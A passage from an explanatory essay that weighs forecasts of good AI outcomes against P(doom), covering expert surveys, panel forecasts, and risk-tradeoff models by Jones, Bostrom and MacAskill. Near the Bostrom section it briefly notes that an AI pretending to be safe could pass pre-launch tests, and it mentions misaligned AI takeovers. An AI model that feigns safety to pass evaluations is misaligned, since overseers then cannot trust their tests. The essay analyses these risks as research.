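| Large gains, unequally shared | Those incomes have grown at least tenfold, but the poorer half of the world still lives worse than a typical person in a rich country does now | 23.4% |
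| Broad flourishing | Incomes in rich countries have grown at least tenfold, and the poorer half lives at least as well as a typical person in a rich country does now | 23.4% |

Her chance of broad flourishing is about a third of the 68.5% that she would get by subtracting her P(doom) from 100%.

The definitions matter as much here as they do for doom. Growth of 2% a year would multiply incomes by more than four by 2100 even without superintelligence, so a threshold of "twice as rich as today" would count ordinary growth as a benefit of AI. The last row would also count a rich dictatorship as flourishing. Marta could add a test for political freedom, but she would then need to decide where the rich dictatorship belongs. If it is permanent, she may already have counted it as a catastrophe.

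A longer period can't lower P(doom), but it can lower the chance of a good outcome, because a world that flourishes in 2050 could be at war by 2070. A forecast of a good outcome should therefore specify the date at which to judge the world, or how long the good conditions have to last. Like a forecast of doom, it should also include its assumptions. Marta might give broad flourishing a much higher chance if she assumed that governments would tax AI companies and spend the money on the poor.

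Some forecasts of whether AI progress will stall look only a few years ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the average answers were 28% for a slow scenario by 2030 and 23% for a rapid one. The experts were predicting what share of the panel's members would pick each scenario as the closest match to the real world of 2030, according to a correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. Their answers therefore aren't ordinary probabilities. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% for the rapid scenario if they expected the members to disagree about how to describe that progress.

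### Existential eucatastrophe

In 2015 Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the name "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. Greaves explains it as an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. If a catastrophe destroys a large part of the future's expected value, a eucatastrophe adds a comparable amount.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and the expected value of our future is currently 20. Researchers then discover a reliable way to align superintelligence, which raises the expected value to 60. The discovery would be a eucatastrophe even if people later wasted the opportunity. Similarly, a takeover could be a catastrophe even though somebody might still escape it.

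Greaves also asks how useful the idea would be in practice. One difficulty is that if the expected value is already 80, extinction would destroy 80 points, but no event could add more than 20. A gain as large as the loss from extinction is possible only if the expected value is 50 or less, so the concept is of little use to optimists.

Good futures may also arrive without any such event. If humanity's prospects improved by half a point a year for eighty years, they would gain 40 points without any single moment that could be called a eucatastrophe. The chance of a eucatastrophe is therefore not the same as the chance of a good outcome, and a forecaster who wants to estimate the chance of a good outcome does better to describe the state of the world at some date.

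### What AI researchers expect

The indirect question in AI Impacts' surveys covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Researchers divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform human workers at every task: "extremely good" (the survey's example is fast-growing human flourishing), "on balance good", roughly neutral, mostly bad and extremely bad.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 68% of the 2,704 researchers who answered in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But the median probability for an "extremely good" outcome, the kind AI companies advertise, was only 10%, compared with 5% for "extremely bad". Much of the researchers' optimism must therefore have come from the milder "on balance good".

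Of the researchers who thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These optimists were such a large group that they made up more than half of all the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes that much chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In a separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019, the median answers to the five parts, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. These add up to only 75%, although each person's answers had to add up to 100%. This can happen when people disagree. If three people are each sure of a different outcome, two of the three give every outcome 0%, so all the medians are 0%. The five medians therefore shouldn't be read as a typical researcher's forecast.

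The two ends of the scale can also move separately. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for extremely bad ones stayed at 5%. Anyone who followed only the estimates of disaster would have missed the change. (Because people like round numbers, the halving may exaggerate how much opinions changed.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The combined mean for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers moved at least some of the probability they took from extremely bad outcomes to the outcomes in between.

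Other polls ask each person to choose a single answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. These figures are shares of researchers, not probabilities. If every researcher thought a good effect had a 60% chance and a terrible one 40%, all of them might choose "good", and the results would not show the 40% chance of a terrible effect.

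The American public is much less hopeful about AI than the experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

### A panel's forecasts of health, wealth and happiness

"Extremely good" is vague, so it helps to ask about measurable outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts about AI's benefits that its panel made between 16 June and 7 July 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

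| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Life expectancy in the United States, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide (0 to 10), 2040 | 5.44 | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

The first two rows describe large gains. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because the people who die of them mostly live in poor places with weak health systems. Some thought AI might save more lives by making those places richer.

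The experts also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They saw a one in ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The experts expected growth of close to 6% in emerging and developing economies, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents feared that AI and robots would do the factory work that has helped poor countries grow rich, or that this work would move back to wealthy countries.

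Poorer economies would still grow faster than richer ones, but the difference would shrink from about 2.4 percentage points to about 1. If we ignore population growth and assume these rates last, a country with a fifth of a rich country's income would catch up in about 70 years at the recent rates and about 170 years at the rates forecast for rapid progress. Everyone would be getting richer, but this outcome would still belong in Marta's row for unequal gains for a long time.

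Surprisingly, forecasters from most groups expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly. They pointed out that even the financial crisis of 2008 and Covid had barely moved it. Some also expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or AI to leave many without a sense of purpose.

People can value a technology highly without becoming more satisfied with their lives. In experiments in 2019, participants wanted an average of about $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, yet worldwide life satisfaction has hardly changed in over a decade. The way satisfaction is measured may be part of the reason. People rate their lives on a scale from the worst to the best life they think possible for them, so if AI makes a better life possible, someone could be much healthier and richer and still give the same rating.

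Two forecasters could therefore agree on every number in the table and disagree about whether it describes a good outcome. Someone who cares most about health would call it good, while someone who cares about how people judge their own lives would call it middling.

None of these figures is a probability of a good outcome, and a median can also hide a serious risk. A few weeks earlier, the same panel had answered questions about disasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These risks hardly affect the median forecast of a life expectancy of 95, because a median is the middle of a forecaster's range. The experts also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest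 democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

So the panel expected both the benefits and the dangers to be larger if AI progresses rapidly. Marta might put the chance of disaster at 2%, flourishing at 8% and something in between at 90% if progress is slow, but at 10%, 50% and 40% if it is rapid. News of a breakthrough would then raise both her P(doom) and her chance of a good outcome.

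### Whether most futures are terrible or wonderful

Many people who discuss P(doom) leave out middling outcomes because they don't expect them. In the simplest version of their view, somebody soon builds an extremely powerful AI. If researchers have solved alignment, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. A graph of how valuable the future might be would then be bimodal, with peaks near 0% and 100% of the possible value. On this view, 1 minus P(doom) is the chance of a wonderful future.

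The short essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* argues for a graph with much more in the middle. Its writer expects the future to look more like the present, a compromise between many people and groups, and gives four reasons:

- AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and on the whole made it more resilient, before anyone builds a system that could permanently disempower humanity.
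- AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman at everything else.
- Alignment may be fairly easy, but people probably won't use it for extremely ambitious moral projects, such as building an AI to do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.
- Humans will find it easier to trade with AI systems than many people suppose.

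Three of these reasons make the peak near zero smaller. The one about moral ambition is perhaps the most persuasive, and only it explains why a world that solves alignment might still fall well short of utopia. A government that controlled an obedient superintelligence might use it to cure diseases and win elections, and never ask what the best possible future would be. The writer therefore thinks people should do more to develop AI advisers that don't flatter their users, and take the welfare of AI systems much more seriously.

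The main weakness of the essay's picture is that a compromise lasts only while nobody can overpower everyone else. If one government or AI system gained that ability, the future could depend on a single set of goals. Extreme outcomes would then be more likely but not certain, because the ruler could care about people a little, as Christiano thought some AI systems might after a takeover.

The shape of the forecast also depends on its date. The world could be an untidy compromise in 2050 and still be on its way to something much better or worse by 2500. A forecaster could therefore draw one broad hump for 2050 and two peaks for 2500 without contradicting herself.

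AI Impacts' survey suggests that many researchers give substantial weight to middling outcomes, because the medians for both extremes are low. But "on balance good" is vague enough to include a world without disease or poverty, which some people would rate near 100% and others much lower. People have to agree on what the top of the scale is before they can agree on the shape of the graph.

### How hard it is to reach a near-best future

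Philosophers can use gambles to compare the value of futures. One future is twice as good as another if a gamble with a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as getting the second for certain.

In one imagined future, a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do mostly as they like and have repaired the natural environment. Most people would probably refuse to swap this world for a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. If they are right to refuse, this world has more than a tenth of the value of the best one, and several quite different societies might be nearly as good as the best.

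Some philosophers think this intuition is mistaken and that a near-best future is a narrow target. One reason is that wealth hasn't made the present world nearly as good as it could be. We are far richer than our ancestors, but many people remain in extreme poverty, and factory farms raise tens of billions of animals a year in terrible conditions. Superintelligence could make people vastly richer without making them care about those who are suffering.

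A rich society could also make moral mistakes that few of its members notice. It would have to decide how many people there should be, whether digital minds matter, how to weigh happiness against suffering, and what to do with other planets and galaxies. If a serious mistake about any one of these would lose most of the future's value, then that value is roughly the product of how well the society does on each question. A society that achieved half of what was possible on each of five such questions would get about 3% of the value of the best future.

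As with Carlsmith's six steps, the result depends on how the factors are related. Suppose each of the five questions has a 50% chance of going perfectly and a 50% chance of ruining everything. If they are independent, the expected value is again 3% of the maximum. If all five go right or wrong together, it is 50%. The true value may be between the two, since people who think carefully about digital minds are more likely to think carefully about animals.

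Another argument for a narrow target rests on the assumption that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable. A happy Earth would then be worth almost nothing compared with what people could do with billions of galaxies, and a near-best future would have to use nearly all of those galaxies for whatever is most valuable.

The target is much wider if value has a ceiling that a fairly small civilisation can approach. But how much this helps depends on how we count harms. If we add up good and bad things separately, with a ceiling on each, even a minute share of resources spent on causing suffering could keep the future far from the best possible. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the target stays wide, but a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

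Another possibility is to multiply people's average wellbeing by a number that rises with the population but levels off. This avoids the sudden jump, because one more happy galaxy would hardly change the result. However, if very bad futures can get worse without limit while good ones can't get much better, the view may imply that early extinction would be safer.

People might also reach a narrow target by aiming for it. With superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, they might agree about what is valuable. Even if they didn't, they could make deals. For example, those who care most about life on Earth could decide what happens here, and those who want to create as many happy lives as possible could have the distant galaxies.

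The chance of agreement depends partly on what morality is like. If good arguments can lead any thoughtful being to the same conclusions, even AI systems with very different origins might come to agree with us. But if people's conclusions depend mostly on the preferences they start with, even people who share a human upbringing probably won't all converge on one small target.

Lena can therefore keep her 80% estimate of a good outcome in 2100 and still give only a 2% chance that humanity ever gets close to the best possible future. The world of a hundred billion happy people would easily meet her definition of a good outcome, even if she thinks that leaving the galaxies empty would waste nearly all of the future's potential value.

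## Weighing good outcomes against the risk in a decision

People who say we should count AI's good outcomes as well as the bad ones may be making either of two arguments. One is that the benefits are large enough to justify building advanced AI despite some risk of catastrophe. The other is that anyone who cares about the future should try to improve it as well as prevent disaster. This second argument isn't a reason to build advanced AI, and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could accept it.

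### When building beats never building

Suppose that going without advanced AI is worth 0, success with it is worth G, and doom costs L. If P is the probability of doom, the expected value of building is:

(1 − P) × G − P × L

The expected value of building is above zero when P(doom) is less than G/(G + L), where G is the value of success and L is the loss from doom. If success is worth 100 and doom is a loss of 200, building beats never building as long as P(doom) is below 33%. If success is worth only 10, the limit drops to just under 5%.

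The formula assumes that success and doom are the only outcomes. Lena and Omar from the previous section both put P(doom) at 10%, but Lena gives a good outcome 80% and a middling one 10%, while Omar gives them 10% and 80%. Suppose they agree that a good outcome is worth 100, a middling one 10 and doom minus 200. The expected value of building is then 61 with Lena's probabilities and minus 2 with Omar's. Lena should want to build and Omar shouldn't, even though they agree on P(doom) and on the value of every outcome.

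Going without AI is also risky. Suppose success is worth 100 and doom is worth minus 200. If going without AI leaves a 5% chance of an equally bad catastrophe that successful AI would have prevented, that option is worth minus 10 instead of 0. The highest acceptable chance of doom from AI then rises from 33% to about 37%.

### What a delay is worth

Besides building superintelligence now or never building it, a government or company can almost always wait until researchers have made it safer. If waiting loses c in value and lowers P(doom) by d, it is worthwhile when d × (G + L) is greater than c, because moving a probability of d from doom to success avoids an expected loss of d × L and adds an expected gain of d × G.

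Suppose again that G is 100 and L is 200, and that P(doom) is 10%. Building now has an expected value of 70. If a five-year delay lowers the risk to 7%, that adds 9, and if the delay itself subtracts 5, building afterward is worth 74. Waiting is therefore better, even though the original 10% risk is far below the 33% limit. Showing that AI's benefits outweigh its risks isn't enough to show that anyone should build it now.

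If AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it would have cured. A delay might also fail to reduce the risk, and P(doom) could go up if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on.

### How much risk extra wealth can justify

G and L are easy to write down but hard to measure. Economists try to measure such things by looking at how much money people will give up for safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this approach to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. (Jones published the final version in a journal in 2024.)

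In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption (the amount people spend on goods and services) by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

A typical American consumes about $40,000 a year, and studies of what people pay for safety put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, about six times as much. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth running. But as people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to what they consume. Once it reaches ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should switch the AI off.

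How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer, and the total extinction risk would be one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

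If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all on either assumption, because the risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and the gain is still 10%. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year.

In the second model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. In two of its columns, the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

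| What each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, an 8% risk of doom is enough to make people refuse infinite wealth, because the wealth would add little to the value of their lives. If a year of life with infinite wealth is worth 7, a year of life today is worth 6. People would therefore gain 1 from success and lose 6 from doom, so the formula G/(G + L) gives a limit of one in seven, or 14%. Jones's figure is half that because people would keep getting richer without AI, at 2% a year.

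### Why longer lives change the answer

Doubling lifespans raises the limit in the middle row from about 5% to 29%. This is because extra consumption adds less to a person's life the more they already have, while in this model a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from some discounting of the future. The case for taking a risk on AI is therefore much stronger for someone who expects it to cure ageing than for someone who expects it only to make people rich.

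Giving more weight to the distant future can move the limit in either direction. For infinite consumption in the middle row, Jones finds that it lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy more of value. If lifespans double, it raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever and the whole future becomes about eleven times as valuable. In a simpler example where the same number of people are born every year, doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and the limit is 50%.

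The 91% figure depends on the death rate staying at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved that rate within a century anyway, AI would only make the change happen sooner, and accepting a risk anywhere near 91% would be absurd.

Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since the same number of people die on average. But extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children. Someone who thinks this makes extinction worse should set a lower limit on risk than he does.

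The benefits and dangers of AI also tend to come together, because a system able to transform the economy is probably more dangerous than one that can't. It is easy to overstate the expected value by unknowingly combining one system's benefits with another's risk. Suppose doom has a value of −200. A modest AI has a 1% risk of doom and a value of 20 if all goes well, while a very powerful one has a 20% risk and a value of 100. The expected value is about 18 for the modest AI and 40 for the powerful one. Combining the powerful AI's benefits with the modest one's risk would give 97, which is wrong for both systems. The modest AI might also deliver some of the same benefits first, which would leave less to gain from the powerful one.

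The model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. Houlden added both in *'The AI Dilemma'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarizes and extends the paper. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made him miss some cases where the model recommends a pause. A small mistake in the calculation can therefore change the advice even when the assumptions stay the same.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

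Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for the growth AI could bring, and how much the planner would pay to reduce it. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In the best case, which they call "cornucopia", the AI's goals fit human flourishing, and the economy could grow 20–30% a year, about as fast as computing power has. In the bad cases, a misaligned AI takes over, and humans die out immediately or later.

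They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and that the world currently spends far too little. The planner may prefer not to build such AI at all if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero and there is an upper limit to how much wellbeing consumption can bring, as in the lower two rows of Jones's table. Without such a limit, the gains from cornucopia can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it. Jones's results suggest that much longer lives could also make building the AI the better choice.

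The case for spending money to reduce the risk is less sensitive to these assumptions than the case for refusing to build AI. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to that person. Across the US population, that comes to around $34 trillion, roughly what the country's economy produces in a year. It would be worth paying that much to remove the risk, but this doesn't show that anyone knows how to remove it. Spending a trillion dollars on research wouldn't be worth it if the research had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of removing a 1% risk.

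Growiec and Prettner considered only AI takeovers in their calculations. They expect the total danger to be greater, since AI could also cause disasters through accidents or misuse.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) largely favours building superintelligence soon, which surprised many readers because Bostrom had introduced the concept of existential risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die fairly soon without one, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine finds a way to stop ageing.

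His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, it could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate they would live for about 1,400 more years. People would therefore gain about 1,360 years if it succeeded (G) and lose 40 if it killed everyone (L). Building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below G/(G + L), which is 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

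At a 97% risk of catastrophe, average lifespan would be the same with or without superintelligence, but that doesn't make the gamble acceptable. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss to double their remaining life. In a later model, he therefore gives extra years less value, using a rate from health economics research. Applying that rate to the simple choice above would lower the limit only to about 93%.

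Jones's limits are much lower, partly because he assumed a smaller gain in lifespan. If we put a lifespan of 1,400 years into the middle row of his table and keep 10% growth, the limit rises from 29% to about 50%. Most of the remaining gap arises because Jones gives less weight to years in the distant future and assumes that people already live for 100 years without AI.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make superintelligence safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today, and launching immediately would give people an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting a year would make almost no difference if it lowered the risk to 18%, because one person in 40 dies during that year in his model, which offsets the benefit of the lower risk. If waiting lowered the risk to 15%, it would add about 40 years to the average life. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it would lower the risk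 by more than about two percentage points.

This calculation exaggerates the cost of a short delay. A death rate of one in 40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At the real rate, a fall of little more than half a percentage point would justify waiting a year. (Over several decades the exaggeration gets smaller, because the people now alive grow old.)

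In Bostrom's model, the best delay is less than ten years for most of the risks and rates of safety progress he tries. An early launch is best when progress is very fast, because the danger is soon small enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but steady. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, it is best never to launch.

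In many cases Bostrom recommends hurrying until AGI exists, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the AGI itself instead of its weaker predecessors. But if competing companies refused to pause, hurrying would only have brought the danger forward. Bostrom also warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good, and that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

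He also suggests choosing a rule for when to launch instead of a date. Developers would test the system repeatedly, launch it soon if it passed, and keep working on it if it failed. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. Real tests may not work like that, because an AI that pretends to be safe, as in Karnofsky's King Lear problem, could be both the most dangerous and the most likely to pass.

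### Whose lives count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are alive now. In the foreword to the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too, but left this out because the text was already so long. When critics on LessWrong complained that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, he replied there that he wouldn't endorse its perspective "all-things-considered". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

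Including future generations can reverse the conclusion. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years if it got through the arrival of superintelligence safely. A 50-year delay would use up 0.005% of that time, so the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points. But most people alive today would die during the delay, before superintelligence could save them. Someone who cares about both groups has to decide how much weight to give each, which no forecast can settle.

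Caring about the distant future doesn't always favour delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, much as Greaves does, that a civilisation built by AI systems after a takeover could still contain an enormous amount of value, so the loss could be much smaller than from a disaster that left no successors. This argument works only if the AI systems have feelings and mostly good lives, and nobody knows whether they would. It also won't persuade people who care about humanity in particular, or about the eight billion people the takeover might kill.

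### People who never agreed to the gamble

A company that launches superintelligence takes the decision for everybody, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing his passengers. No sane passenger would agree. The jump also fails on expected value, since a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an average loss of nearly five months. The passengers might agree if one of them were dying and needed to reach a hospital, which is closer to Bostrom's view of our situation, but the driver would still have to ask them first.

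Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and says he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out.

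His claim about what most people want is a guess, though a survey could test it. Opinions would probably vary a lot with age and health. By Bostrom's reasoning, old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they will probably die sooner or have less to lose. A ban would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, including some who would have taken the risk. Still, most people think failing to save someone's life is different from exposing them to a deadly danger without their consent, and expected-value calculations don't include that difference.

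The people who make the decision may also gain much more from success than everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another essay on timing, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. It warns that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a company's owners will launch a system at any risk below 20%, and the risk is currently 30%, so they wait. If a new technique cuts the risk to 15%, they will launch, and the danger to the world from that system will rise from zero to 15%.

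### Surviving and flourishing

The second argument for counting good outcomes doesn't ask anyone to accept a risk. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

- Surviving, or S, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment.
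- Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid this, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

The expected value of the future is S × F. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and add (1 − S) × F. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F to 1 and add S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger than the first by this ratio:

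S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F)

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The first row is close to MacAskill's own view. On those numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the 20% risk of catastrophe.

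The ratio is greater than 1 whenever S is higher than F, and it depends heavily on F. Marta puts S, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, at 68.5%. If she thinks the surviving futures will achieve 10% of what is possible (F = 10%), her ratio is about 20. If she thinks they will achieve 80%, it is about 0.5, and preventing catastrophe would gain more than improving those futures. She should choose the lower value of F only if she accepts that a near-best future is a narrow target.

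Accepting the low figure involves accepting a comparison in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, an essay that supports MacAskill. The essay argues that if the future would otherwise be near the best possible, losing half its value because people use only half of space well is as bad as a one in two chance of extinction. Many people would much rather leave half the galaxies empty than take that chance. By the gamble test from the previous section, they believe a future with half the galaxies empty is worth more than half of the best future, so they should use a higher F.

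Another objection is that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations could improve a disappointing future. F already allows for this, because it is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. If Marta thinks later generations have a 50% chance of turning a future worth 10% into one worth 100%, her F should be 55%. With S at 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to about 3. The objection is therefore a good reason to use a higher F only for someone who thinks such improvements are likely. MacAskill expects some decisions about advanced AI, such as who controls it and what values it has, to have lasting effects.

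He also argues that preventing extinction may do less good than expected, because a world that only just avoided destroying itself is probably badly coordinated and may go on to waste its future. If F is 10% on average but only 4% in the worlds that need saving, preventing a catastrophe is worth less than half as much as it seems.

He suggests that people's expected ratio may be larger than their median estimate if they give some probability to extreme ratios. This could mislead people who are unsure about F, because they should decide what to work on by comparing expected gains rather than by averaging the ratio. Suppose S is 99%, and F is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The ratio is 9,801 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of about 4,900. But the expected gain is 49.5% of the best future's value from perfecting the future and 0.5% from removing all risk, so the first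 gain is only 99 times the second.

The model also leaves out ordinary reasons to prevent a catastrophe. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, the forum post that introduced the essays, says that they consider only what is best for the long-term future. It mentions not wanting yourself and everyone you love to die as another important moral reason. In the book-length version, MacAskill adds that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

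### Whether P(utopia) matters more than P(doom)

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the more extreme argument that people should care about P(utopia) rather than P(doom). It assumes total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the total happiness across all lives, and compares three outcomes. In the first, humanity dies out, which counts as zero. In the second, a superintelligence with ordinary human values fills the reachable galaxies with ten billion happy people per star. In the third, which the post treats as utopia, a superintelligence uses all the available energy to create good experiences. The post estimates that the third outcome would be at least 10¹⁵ times better than the second, so nearly all the expected value comes from it.

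The factor of 10¹⁵ is about right under the post's assumptions. The Sun gives off roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain uses about 20, so one star could power 2 × 10²⁵ brains, which is 2 × 10¹⁵ times ten billion. A reader objected that ten billion people per star is strangely few for a superintelligence to settle for, since the Earth alone already supports about eight billion. But even if the second outcome had a million times as many people, the third would still be more than a billion times better.

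This doesn't show that P(utopia) matters more than P(doom), because utopia is possible only if humanity avoids doom. Suppose P(doom) is 50% and the chance of utopia if humanity survives is 10%, so P(utopia) is 5%. Removing the risk of doom would double P(utopia) to 10%, and so would raising the chance of utopia if humanity survives from 10% to 20%. The enormous number cancels out of this comparison and only makes the second outcome negligible. The comparison therefore reduces to MacAskill's model, with F equal to the chance of utopia if humanity survives.

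The post also left out compromises. For a utilitarian, an AI that devoted half the universe to creating happiness and half to other aims would be about half as good as an AI with purely utilitarian aims, and it might be much more likely. A 1% chance of the whole universe is worth 1% of the best outcome, while a 10% chance of half of it is worth 5%. The post's writer accepted this criticism in the comments and agreed that the original framework was wrong. In the revised version, the question is how much influence utilitarian values will have on AI, rather than whether they will control it completely.

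Several readers disliked the supposed utopia. One said that turning galaxies, hills and dogs into simulated brains sounded like a nightmare. Another saw the argument as an invitation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all do. If utilitarians worked on getting their own values into AI and left everyone else to prevent extinction, followers of every religion and ideology could do the same, leaving nobody to work on the danger they all share.

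### Where effort achieves more

MacAskill's ratio of 36 compares solving one problem completely with solving the other completely, and nobody can do either. Working on flourishing has a much smaller advantage when the improvements are partial. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8% of the best future's value and raising S by one point adds 0.1%, so raising F adds eight times as much.

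The choice may therefore depend on how much each kind of work can achieve for the same effort. Suppose a billion dollars could either lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point or raise F by a tenth of a point. Spending it on survival would add 0.1%, and spending it on flourishing would add 0.08%, so survival would be the better use of the money despite the ratio of 36. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing is more neglected, because most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but he considers the uncertain effectiveness of that work the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

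It is easier to see how to measure progress on survival, since researchers can test whether a technique stops an AI from deceiving them. No similar test shows whether a policy for governing other galaxies has raised F from 10% to 10.1%. Someone who tries to shape the distant future could also make it worse by promoting mistaken values. MacAskill tries to avoid this by aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a world that has very low existential risk and many different moral views, and is well placed to work out what would be best without having already settled on one ideal.

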